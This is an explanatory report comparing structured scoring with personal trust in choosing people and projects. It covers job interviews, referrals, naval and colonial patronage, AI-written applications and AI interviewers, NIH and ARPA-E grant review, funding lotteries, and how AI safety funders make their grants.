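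Suppose an employer interviews two applicants and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the employer will get the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview (validity 0.42) and about 56% of the time with an unstructured one (validity 0.19), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The validity of interviews varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that unstructured interviews have no validity in about one setting in ten. They also estimate that in about one setting in ten, the validity of structured interviews falls below 0.18, roughly the average for unstructured interviews, so an employer who writes down a list of questions can't assume that they are good ones.

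Earlier estimates were higher because of a statistical correction. When a firm hires only high scorers, researchers can't see how low scorers would have done, and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjusted it upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, they had tested existing employees, whom the firm had chosen in some other way. Those studies needed little adjustment, yet researchers applied a large one.

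Removing the correction for range restriction reduced the estimated validity of general mental ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31, and newer data reduced it to 0.23. Some psychologists object that Sackett and colleagues made too many subjective choices and now underrate ability tests. But the revision strengthens the case for structured interviews over unstructured ones, because the gap in validity grew from 0.13 to 0.23.

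Structured interviews also shut out fewer Black Americans, whose average score is 0.79 standard deviations below white Americans' on ability tests, 0.32 below in unstructured interviews and 0.23 below in structured ones. On these figures, an employer can replace an ability test with a good structured interview and hire a more diverse workforce without losing accuracy. Structured interviews take more staff time, though, and someone has to write questions that suit the job. Years of experience, which many job advertisements demand, have a validity of only 0.07.

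### What a referral reveals

Firms rely on personal trust when their employees recommend people they know. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and Housman, 2015) examined personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and technology. Referred applicants looked about as skilled on paper as other applicants, but they were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were about as productive as other hires on most measures and much less likely to quit. Referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, and referred technology workers produced more patents.

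Referred workers were also more profitable in the call centres and trucking firms, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit. An employee who has done the job knows what is unpleasant about it and can guess which friends would put up with it. The job test that Hoffman and colleagues studied also reduced turnover.

In *Why the Referential Treatment?* (2016), Amanda Pallais and Emily Sands report three field experiments on referrals in an online labour market. Referred workers performed better and stayed longer than their visible characteristics predicted, and they did especially well when working directly with the person who had referred them. Pallais and Sands found no evidence that they worked harder to protect that person's standing or the friendship. Referrals were therefore useful mainly as soft information about the worker, and secondarily because friends make good teammates.

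Hiring through referrals disadvantages people whom no employee thinks to mention. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), by Lori Beaman, Niall Keleher and Jeremy Magruder, describes a recruitment drive they ran for a firm in Malawi. Men who could refer anyone referred few women. Men asked specifically for a woman were able to find qualified ones, so they knew suitable women. Paying men more when the person they referred performed well did not change whom they chose, and women did not refer enough strong female candidates to make up the difference.

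A firm that measures only its referred workers' performance would never notice this loss, because the qualified women don't appear in its records. The experiment also suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell employees what kind of candidate the firm is missing. This adds a small written rule to the trust network while still using the employees' private knowledge.

### Governors, captains and customs clerks

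Patronage, meaning appointment at the discretion of someone in power, is the equivalent in government. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, could appoint governors freely. A civil service reform then ended that right and gave an independent board a say. Xu traced which governors were connected to the minister through ancestry, the aristocracy, or the same elite schools and universities.

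In Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu reports that connected governors earned 10% more under patronage. Each post had a fixed salary, so they earned more by getting better colonies, which were larger, closer to London and less deadly to settlers. Governors also raised 4% less tax revenue a year while they were connected, largely because they gave more exemptions to the settler elite. Colonies with less revenue invested less in infrastructure and other public goods. The salary and revenue gaps both disappeared after the reform.

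The 4% figure comes from comparing each governor with himself under different ministers. Governors served six-year terms while ministers in London changed, so the same man in the same colony might work for a friend one year and a stranger the next. The loss therefore shows that governors did a worse job when a friend was in charge, perhaps because they had less to fear from him, but not that ministers had picked less able people.

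*Patronage for Productivity* (Voth and Xu, 2019) examines whether patrons can spot talent, using data on 5,848 Royal Navy officers between 1690 and 1849. The most important promotion was to post-captain, which gave an officer command of a larger warship. The Admiralty in London had to confirm each one. Voth and Xu counted an officer as connected if he shared ancestry with one of the two most senior naval leaders, within 16 steps on a family tree. A 16-step link was closer than the link between about 80% of random pairs from Britain's elite.

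Officers promoted by a relative had fought about as well as others before promotion and fought better afterwards. They had about 0.13 more successes (captures, sinkings or battles fought) a year, when the sample average was 0.18. The advantage persisted after the relative left office, so it did not depend on continuing favours. It also remained when Voth and Xu compared captains of the same ship.

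Duels between two ships are a particularly good test, because captains usually met their opponents by chance. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Voth and Xu reported that British ships won 67% of 172 duels, but 87% of those in which a connected officer was in command. Connected officers lost as often as others, but only 3% of their duels ended without a result, compared with 24% of other officers' duels. An admiral might well know from family life that a young man was stubborn and liked risk, which would be hard to detect with a written examination.

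Connected officers may have been better sailors because they grew up around the navy. Voth and Xu's later *Legacy on Deck* found that officers' sons captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died. If families passed on skill, an admiral who favoured relatives would have picked good captains without knowing anything special about them. But if a naval upbringing explained everything, connected officers should also have done noticeably better before promotion, and they did not. Losing a ship also hurt a connected officer's chances of promotion more than an unconnected one's, which is hard to explain by favouritism alone.

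The navy combined patronage with an examination and promotion by seniority. An aspiring lieutenant needed six years at sea and a pass from a board of captains. After promotion to post-captain, an officer rose strictly by seniority. Patrons therefore had the most influence over the important promotion to post-captain, and they chose among men who had already qualified and often had a fighting record. The examination was also open to influence. Horatio Nelson's uncle chaired the board that passed him at 19. But the navy needed lieutenants who could sail, and Voth and Xu think the examiners took the test seriously.

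The United States went further in replacing patrons with examinations. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required them for some federal employees, including many in the largest customs districts. At the time, the Customs Service collected more than half of federal revenue (Cato Institute research brief, 2022). In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez (2024) found that customs employees covered by the act had better professional backgrounds and left less often, but that the cost of collecting each dollar did not fall significantly.

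Moreira and Pérez think the reform failed to improve performance because it covered too few posts. Districts hired more people into posts that were exempt from the examination, which distorted their staffing. The law also didn't change how top managers were appointed, and there is some evidence that those managers affected how well a district performed. The result is therefore better evidence about partial reform than about what examinations could achieve if they covered all the posts that affect performance.

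The examinations also let in people whom patronage had excluded for lack of connections, but they excluded people without much schooling. Moreira and Pérez's companion study, *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?*, found that the law brought in more educated people with few connections but fewer people from lower-income backgrounds.

### Who pays for a bad choice

A patron who suffers when an appointee fails has a good reason to choose carefully. The Admiralty needed captains who would win, and its members' own reputations depended on the fleet. Some admirals also had money at stake. Friedman, in *History, Institutions and Economics*, describes how the navy sold captured ships and divided the proceeds, including a share for the admiral whose orders the captain was sailing under. This money explains why admirals at sea chose carefully better than it explains why relatives in London did, since the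 relatives didn't necessarily command the captains they promoted.

An employee who refers a friend may have to work next to that friend every day. A colonial minister had less to lose from a bad appointment. If a governor gave tax exemptions to rich settlers, the colony's public works suffered, but the people who would have used them had little influence over the minister's career. The recruiters in the job-test study also rarely had to supervise the people they hired.

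The cases differ in other ways too. A captured ship is easy to count, and the navy kept detailed records of battles, whereas a governor could hide a favour in the tax rules. The British navy study looked at whom patrons chose, while the colonial study looked at how officials behaved when a friend was their superior. Comparing the navy with the Colonial Office therefore can't by itself establish that the patron's own losses made the difference.

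Variation within the navy is better evidence. Voth and Xu compared promotions under 49 Admiralty boards and found that some boards rewarded fighting records while others favoured family. Connected officers performed particularly well if they had been promoted by a board that rewarded merit, and worse the more biased the board was. During major wars, when a bad captain could lose the country a battle, boards put more weight on merit and less on family. War also gave officers more chances to show their ability, so boards may have chosen better partly because they had more evidence.

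For an employer, this suggests giving discretion to managers who will have to work with the person they choose. Hoffman and colleagues similarly suggest telling recruiters how their hires turn out and tying the recruiters' pay more closely to the results.

### Applications that AI can write

Employers have long used written applications to judge strangers, but AI can now write a good one in seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the effect on coding jobs with bids between $30 and $250 on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers around the world send a short proposal and a price.

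Before AI, a proposal tailored to the job was a good sign, even though the text revealed little about coding ability. Workers spent less than two minutes on the average proposal, but tailoring took some effort, and more capable workers found that effort more worthwhile. Economists, following Michael Spence's work in the 1970s, call this a costly signal. An employer can learn from such a signal only while weaker workers find it too much trouble to copy.

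Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before AI tools spread, a grade one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. After March 2024, the same difference was equivalent to a cut of about $15. Better-tailored proposals had also predicted which hired workers would complete the job successfully, but they no longer did. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that workers had spent longer on were less well tailored.

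Employers put more weight on reputation instead. A reputation score one standard deviation higher had been worth about as much as a $28 price cut, and afterwards it was worth about $46. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible in a worker's profile, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in the ability that proposals used to reveal. Reputation therefore could not replace the proposals, and talented newcomers had none to show.

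To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and removed the proposals from it. Employers then hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation removed the signal completely, so the real effect by 2024 was probably smaller. Employers in the model gained slightly, by less than 1%, because workers competed harder on price and the lower wages more than made up for the weaker hires. The abler workers bore most of the loss, so employers on such a website have little reason to fix the problem.

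Ordinary job applications may remain more informative, since a CV also lists schools and past employers that AI can't easily invent. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues at Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from weaker ones by 4 to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so these applicants did not get more interviews. Recruiters valued a good human-written letter more highly when they knew that applicants were using AI. Research funders face a similar problem because they also choose among strangers partly on their writing.

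Referrals are an obvious alternative, because a colleague who has worked with someone doesn't need a cover letter to judge them. The shift towards reputation on Freelancer.com resembles a move to referrals, but reputation scores are public, and more than 99.9% of the applications came from workers who had never worked for the employer they applied to. If firms return to referrals, they will probably get workers who stay longer but miss more of the people their employees don't think to mention.

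### Interviews that AI conducts

AI can also make structured interviews cheap enough to give to almost everyone. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment, run with a recruitment company, on about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Eligible applicants were randomly assigned a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

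In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The share of all applicants who started work and were still there a month later was 17% higher in the AI group. Much of that increase came from the extra offers. But among applicants who had accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be employed after a month, so the recruiters had not filled the extra places with worse people.

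*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a later version of the study, attributes the gain to consistency. Human recruiters conduct the same interview in slightly different ways, and some forget to ask about things that matter. The AI varied less and still responded to what each applicant said. In terms of the earlier algebra, it reduced noise in the information that reached the judge. The paper also reports that the new hires were no less productive.

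The AI may not account for all of the improvement. Recruiters in the human group scored only interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group scored interviews they had taken no part in. Recruiters may judge an interview differently when they read the transcript than when they have just conducted it. A firm could test this without AI by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another score it.

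Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by AI than to those interviewed by recruiters. But when they decided whom to hire, they put less weight on the AI interview scores and more on the language test.

Applicants mostly accepted the change. When they had a choice, 78% picked the AI, although they had lower average test scores than those who picked a person. Sex discrimination was reported by 3.3% of applicants after an AI interview, compared with 6% after a human one. But 5% ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the AI had technical trouble in 7% of interviews.

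*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one company, one labour market and one kind of job. After the experiment ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company, and he will continue to use its data.

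## Do scored panels or trusted individuals pick better research?

Research funders wait much longer than employers to find out whether they chose well. Studies suggest that NIH panels can tell strong applications from weak ones but have trouble ranking the strong ones. NIH reviewers favour work close to their own, but they also judge it better. There is less evidence on trusted individuals. At a US energy agency, officials who overruled reviewers' scores picked projects that did about as well in the short term as highly scored ones, but nobody tracked the projects they turned down.

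### From reviewers' scores to a funding line

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) describes how the NIH reviews applications for its main grant, the R01, which pays for a single project and at the time averaged $1.7 million over three to five years. A standing panel called a study section meets three times a year and reviews 40 to 80 applications each time. It has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Up to three members read each application closely and score it before the meeting, and the panel drops the lowest-rated applications. Those members then present each remaining application, the panel discusses it, and every member votes privately on a scale that now runs from 1 (best) to 9.

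The overall impact score is the average vote multiplied by ten. If twenty members vote 2 and ten vote 3, the average is 2.33 and the score is 23. NIH then turns many of these scores into percentiles by comparing them with others from the same study section. An application at the 12th percentile did better than about 88% of the others, so a lenient panel can't win more money for its field by giving everyone good scores.

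Under the old system, an institute with a payline at the 15th percentile would fund that application and usually reject one at the 18th. Li called this last step "largely mechanical" and found that institutes departed from the order of scores in less than 4% of cases. A government audit found more discretion, reporting that 13% of the R01 applications funded between 2003 and 2007 had scores worse than the payline, according to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016).

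### How well the scores predict results

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether review scores predicted the results of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH had funded since 1980. They compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and they controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and university. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The reviewers had apparently learned something from the applications that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

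Many of those grants had scores too poor to win funding today, so Fang and colleagues reanalysed only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being picked, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

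The 1% figure understates how useful the scores are. In the same analysis, each percentile point of improvement went with about 9.6 more citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile would be expected to receive 96 more than one at the 15th. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291. Luck hides a difference of that size in any one grant, but the difference would add up over thousands. Some of it may be spurious. Fang and colleagues point out that papers came to attract more citations over these decades while paylines became stricter, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, but their comparison covered the whole range of scores.

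Reviewers also disagree about which applications are good. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among reviewers who scored the same application. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores for more weaknesses, but one reviewer might treat three weaknesses as minor while another treated them as fatal. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) reports that Pier and Brauer's team had earlier found that discussion increased the disagreement between panels.

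The experiment was a hard test of agreement because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Reviewers agree more easily on what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35% of the time on the top ones.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied a wider range of applications, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from who reviewed them. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders, below the 0.75 that would count as good. Steady differences in how harsh or lenient reviewers were accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement, so weeding out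 the harsh or lenient ones would probably improve reliability very little. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular application.

A funder can reduce such noise by adding reviewers, but it needs many. In the earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.17 to 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, but NIH usually assigns three to read each application closely.

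### Reviewers who judge work close to their own

A reviewer who works on the same problem as an applicant probably understands the application best, but may also want that line of research to get more money. Li measured both effects at NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). The 2013 draft gives the method in detail and covers 93,558 applications.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH already bars co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing an application or voting on it, so this mostly measures shared scientific interests. But good scientists get cited more, so an applicant with many close reviewers may simply deserve to win.

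To get around this, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary members. Permanent members have more influence because they read eight to ten applications each and attend every discussion, while temporary members read one or two and often miss the other discussions. But the two groups have nearly identical publication records, and many scientists serve in both roles at different times. Li could therefore compare applicants at the same meeting who had each been cited by one reviewer, some by a permanent member and others by a temporary one. Their applications are equally good on average, so if those cited by permanent members win more often, the likely reason is that their reviewers have more say.

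Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications. R01 applicants often propose work that is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they win. Li matched each application's title to articles the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then measured the application's quality by the citations those articles later received.

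Of all applications, 21.4% won funding. Each additional permanent reviewer who had cited the applicant raised the chance of winning by 0.7 percentage points, and bias accounted for about 0.5 of those points. That helped an applicant as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation.

The same reviewers also made the panel more discerning. Each extra 100 future citations raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.67 percentage points if their one close reviewer was a temporary member, and by 1.09 points if that reviewer was permanent. Close reviewers were inclined to be generous but were also more likely to spot weaknesses, so having one could hurt a weak applicant.

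Li then estimated what NIH would have funded if panels had treated these applicants like any others. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and applicants close to permanent members would have won 4.5% fewer grants. The funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the loss as around 3%, based on the published version of Li's study. Keeping close reviewers was therefore slightly better than excluding them, and Li concluded that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

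One objection is that citations also reflect insiders' preferences, since a reviewer who has cited an applicant before will probably do so again. That shouldn't distort the main comparison, because Li compared applicants whom the same number of reviewers had cited. But citations may still undervalue research that no established group cares about. Li also told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks "clubby". That loss wouldn't appear in the data, because the student never applies.

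Which panel an applicant gets matters more than this trade-off. In the median study section, an application one standard deviation better was about 6.3% more likely to win. In a study section at the 75th percentile, it was 13.3% more likely. In the bottom quarter to third of study sections, better applications did worse, though Li notes that those panels may have had other aims, such as helping new investigators.

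Other evidence also favours reviewers who know the field. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj found in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (2024) that evaluators' ability to predict a project's results depended on their expertise in its specific area. Italy chooses by lot the committees that qualify academics for promotion, which makes it possible to test the effect of evaluators' general research ability. Makany and Zinovyeva found in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (2026) that committees with better-published members approved people whose work was later cited more and rejected people whose work was later cited less. If those committees had only been stricter, the people they rejected should have been better too.

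However, serving reduces such reviewers' own research output. Members of Italian committees assessed hundreds of candidates over two years and lost about a fifth of a typical year's publications as a result. The most productive researchers lost the most and were especially unlikely to volunteer again.

### Friends on a Swedish committee

Personal ties can influence a panel's scores even when the connected members abstain. In a 1997 paper, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analyzed 114 applications for postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. Applicants with a tie to a committee member got higher competence scores than equally productive applicants without one. The council's rules barred members from scoring applicants they had ties to, so the extra points came from other members. Women also had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get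 the same competence score.

Wennerås and Wold compared scores with applicants' past publications and didn't follow their later work, so, unlike Li, they couldn't test whether the committee knew something good about the connected applicants. But the Swedish result is a reason to be wary of conflict-of-interest rules, which can exclude the person who knows an applicant best while that person's friends continue the favouritism.

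### Programme directors who overrule the scores

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, lets one person largely decide which proposals to fund. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms, so they have no long career at the agency to protect. Each director chooses a technical problem, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and invites short concept papers on it. Applicants whose papers look promising write full proposals, which outside reviewers score from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management. Applicants can reply to the reviews before the director recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees with the director.

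ARPA-E collects scores on proposals but leaves its directors free to ignore them, so researchers can compare the scores with the directors' choices. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. It excluded ARPA-E's open competitions because several directors share those decisions.

For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won on average score alone. For example, the battery programme funded 9 of 74 proposals, so its cut-off was the ninth-highest score. They called a project "promoted" if it won despite falling below the cut-off. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted.

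The directors did give weight to the reviewers' scores, and an extra point on the average raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. But they particularly liked proposals that had a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who gave a high score, and a low score from someone else did little to put them off. A proposal scored 5, 3 and 1 would be more likely to win than one scored 3, 3 and 3, though the averages are equal. Directors also favoured proposals that a reviewer had called "creative" over others with the same average score.

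Promoted projects were about as likely as the others to lead to a publication, a patent application or some commercial progress. The exception was projects that at least one reviewer had scored very low, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The sample was too small to rule out large differences. For example, promoted projects were 5.5 points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

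The promoted projects may have kept up because the directors saw merit that the average score missed. Another possible explanation is that the scores predicted short-term results so poorly that projects picked at random would have kept up too, as Fang and colleagues' analysis of NIH might suggest. Telling these apart would require data on what became of the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, which Goldstein and Kearney did not have. ARPA-E also aims for a few projects that transform the energy system, which could take decades. Kearney works as an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

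Giving officials discretion doesn't mean they will use it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research in most fields outside medicine, once let its staff spend up to 5% of the budget on exploratory grants without the normal peer review. They spent about 0.6%, according to the Good Science Project, although an evaluation judged the grants highly successful. ARPA-E's short terms and culture of risk-taking may explain why its directors did use their discretion. Averaging reviewers' scores can favor cautious proposals, and another way around this is a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel doesn't like. The think tank IFP recommends that agencies try it.

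### Scientists who get years of freedom

Supporters of trusting individuals often cite the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that backs scientists for years at a time and lets them change direction. In a 2011 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as you would expect if they were taking more risks.

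But Hughes chooses people it expects to do brilliantly, and it may have noticed promise that didn't show in the earlier records Azoulay and colleagues used to match the two groups. If so, its investigators would have outperformed the other group on any kind of grant. Hughes also uses panels of scientists to choose its investigators, so the study is better evidence for long, flexible funding than for letting one trusted person decide whom to fund.

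### Two weeks or ten months

Trusted individuals have a much clearer advantage in speed. In the years Li studied, NIH took about four months to review an application and another four to six to start paying for it. Fast Grants, a COVID-19 programme, promised decisions in under 14 days. That is at least 17 times faster, though it compares a promised decision time with NIH's time to first payment. Fast Grants' largest grants were $500,000, less than a third of the average R01, so a mistake also cost less.

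Government agencies can also move quickly if they let staff decide. IFP credits NSF with responding to COVID-19 faster than NIH by using fast grants of its own. None of this shows that quick decisions are as good as slow ones, but in the spring of 2020, slightly better projects would hardly have been worth waiting an extra eight months for.

### Drawing lots among the good applications

If reviewers can recognise good applications but can't rank them, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which a panel screens out weak applications and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that NIH then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities. When they wrote, New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants. The paper reporting the experiment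 with 43 reviewers also proposes a partial lottery.

A lottery saves reviewers the time they spend arguing over small differences, and no friend on the committee can influence the draw. Applicants who lose can truthfully be told that it was by chance. However, a lottery ignores what reviewers know. Even in Fang and colleagues' data, grants at the 2nd percentile or better received clearly more citations than the rest. Li's close reviewers improved the panel's choices, and a draw would lose some of that improvement. It would also ignore the support of a reviewer who champions a proposal, which ARPA-E's directors look for. If one reviewer's enthusiasm is a sign of a breakthrough, funders should be most reluctant to choose among those proposals by lottery.

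A fair test would fund some applications by score and others by lottery, then compare the results years later. Such experiments are still uncommon. Boudreau (2026) reviewed randomised experiments on working peer-review systems and found little research on cause and effect in those systems.

Lotteries also reward people who enter more often, which mattered less when a proposal took months to write. If each application that passes the screen has a 10% chance, a scientist with six such applications has a 47% chance of winning at least one grant, and a scientist with forty is almost certain to win one.

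### Application caps and political review

AI has made proposals much easier to produce. In July 2025, NIH responded by limiting each lead scientist to six applications a year, starting that September. It said that one scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own ideas. The cap is easier to enforce than the rule about AI, because NIH can't reliably tell who wrote an application. But the cap affects few people, since most scientists never submitted that many, and it doesn't stop thousands of others from sending in one or two more each.

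In April 2026 the European Research Council tightened its rules on resubmission to limit applications, citing rising numbers and the strain on reviewers. Researchers objected, and it partly reversed the change within two weeks, as Makany and Zinovyeva report. If reviewers disagree as much as the studies suggest, a cap on resubmissions is hard on applicants, because someone rejected by an unlucky draw of reviewers loses the chance to try again with different ones.

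Funding decisions in the United States now rely even less on panels. About half of NIH's institutes used paylines before NIH abolished them, according to the biology federation FASEB. In NIH (2026), the institutes' directors wrote that the new strategy made official what many of them already did, though applicants may find it harder to judge their chances from a score. Besides scientific merit, directors must now consider how grants are spread across regions and individual scientists. By August 2026 each institute had published the topics it may take into account, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations* (2026).

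President Trump's executive order of August 2025, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", requires senior political appointees at every federal agency to review grants and directs them not to routinely defer to peer reviewers. The newsletter The Research Policy Dispatch describes the order as groundwork for broader intervention in award decisions.

Elected governments have a reasonable case for setting priorities for public money, since Li showed that scientists favour their own specialities. But the evidence for discretion is about people who know the science. ARPA-E's directors are technical experts, and the NIH reviewers who judged best were those whose own work was closest to the applicant's. An appointee who overrules a panel without that knowledge is more like the bail judges who overruled a risk score after a few minutes with the file.

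NIH still scores applications, so researchers could eventually test the new system as Goldstein and Kearney tested ARPA-E. They would need to know which funded grants a payline would have rejected and who decided to fund them. They could also track the high-scoring applications that directors or appointees turned down, since Li's method of matching applications to later articles also works for rejected scientists.

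## Should funders of AI safety replace personal networks with scoring rubrics?

Funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, find and judge many projects through people they know. A scoring rubric would make their decisions easier to contest and probably more consistent. Nobody can yet show that it would pick better projects, because funders can rarely observe how a grant affected the risk of a catastrophe. The main evidence offered for personal networks has a similar problem, and members of the network judged that evidence themselves.

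### How the main funders decide

Many of these funders grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The amounts below are rough estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026).

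| Funder | AI safety money in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who judges projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own grantmakers |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Staff who advise wealthy donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Evaluators whom one donor trusts |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | Closed in August | Part-time fund managers |

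Holden Karnofsky, who approved Open Philanthropy's grants with Tuna, explained its approach in *Projects, People and Processes* (2017). A donor can evaluate each project, choose good people and defer to them, or set up criteria and a procedure, as NIH does. Karnofsky preferred to choose people because Open Philanthropy was hoping for a few great successes that would make up for many failures. When a donor must be convinced of each project, staff tend to recommend the grants that are easiest to justify instead of the ones they think best. But Karnofsky knew of no quick, reliable way to evaluate people, and he admitted that staff with this much freedom might base their decisions on relationships.

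His safeguard was a "50/40/10" rule. He and Tuna wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of a staff member's grants, and to see how another 40% might look exciting to someone who knew more. They would defer completely on the last 10% if the possible harm was manageable. A staff member who recommended twenty grants could therefore include two that neither he nor Tuna saw any case for.

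Coefficient Giving has since moved further towards choosing people. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its team leaders wrote that staff increasingly work out which organisation the field lacks and headhunt someone to found it. They closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this.

Longview finds many of its projects through a large network of advisers. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, examined its methods in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (2023). Longview's staff fill in a standard template covering how a project is supposed to reduce risk, what harm it might do and whether someone else would fund it. Townsend thought the process was solid, but he saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded. He also disclosed that Giving What We Can had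 started the fund and belonged to the same legal entity as Longview, so this outside check came from within the same network.

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects, and it used numbers more than the other funders did. One manager investigated each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. The fund approved an application if its average score was above a threshold. That threshold had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 but was 2.9 when the fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* in 2023. An application with scores of 4, 3 and 1 averages 2.67, so it would have been funded under the old threshold but not the new one. The managers had no shared list of what earned a 3, though they published fictionalised examples of applications that narrowly passed or failed, as in *The Grant Decision Boundary*.

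The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn enters how much to defer to each Recommender. Software then turns these judgments into grants. In 2025, twelve Recommenders recommended $34.3 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Before Recommenders see an application, the applicant normally needs a small advance grant from one of the "trusted individuals" whom Tallinn or an adviser has picked.

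Trusting individuals hasn't made this process quick. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that a round takes six to eight months, although the advance grants usually arrive within a month. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in four rounds, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had over 200 applications and a suggested 30 hours to review them, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still thought the process was breaking down.

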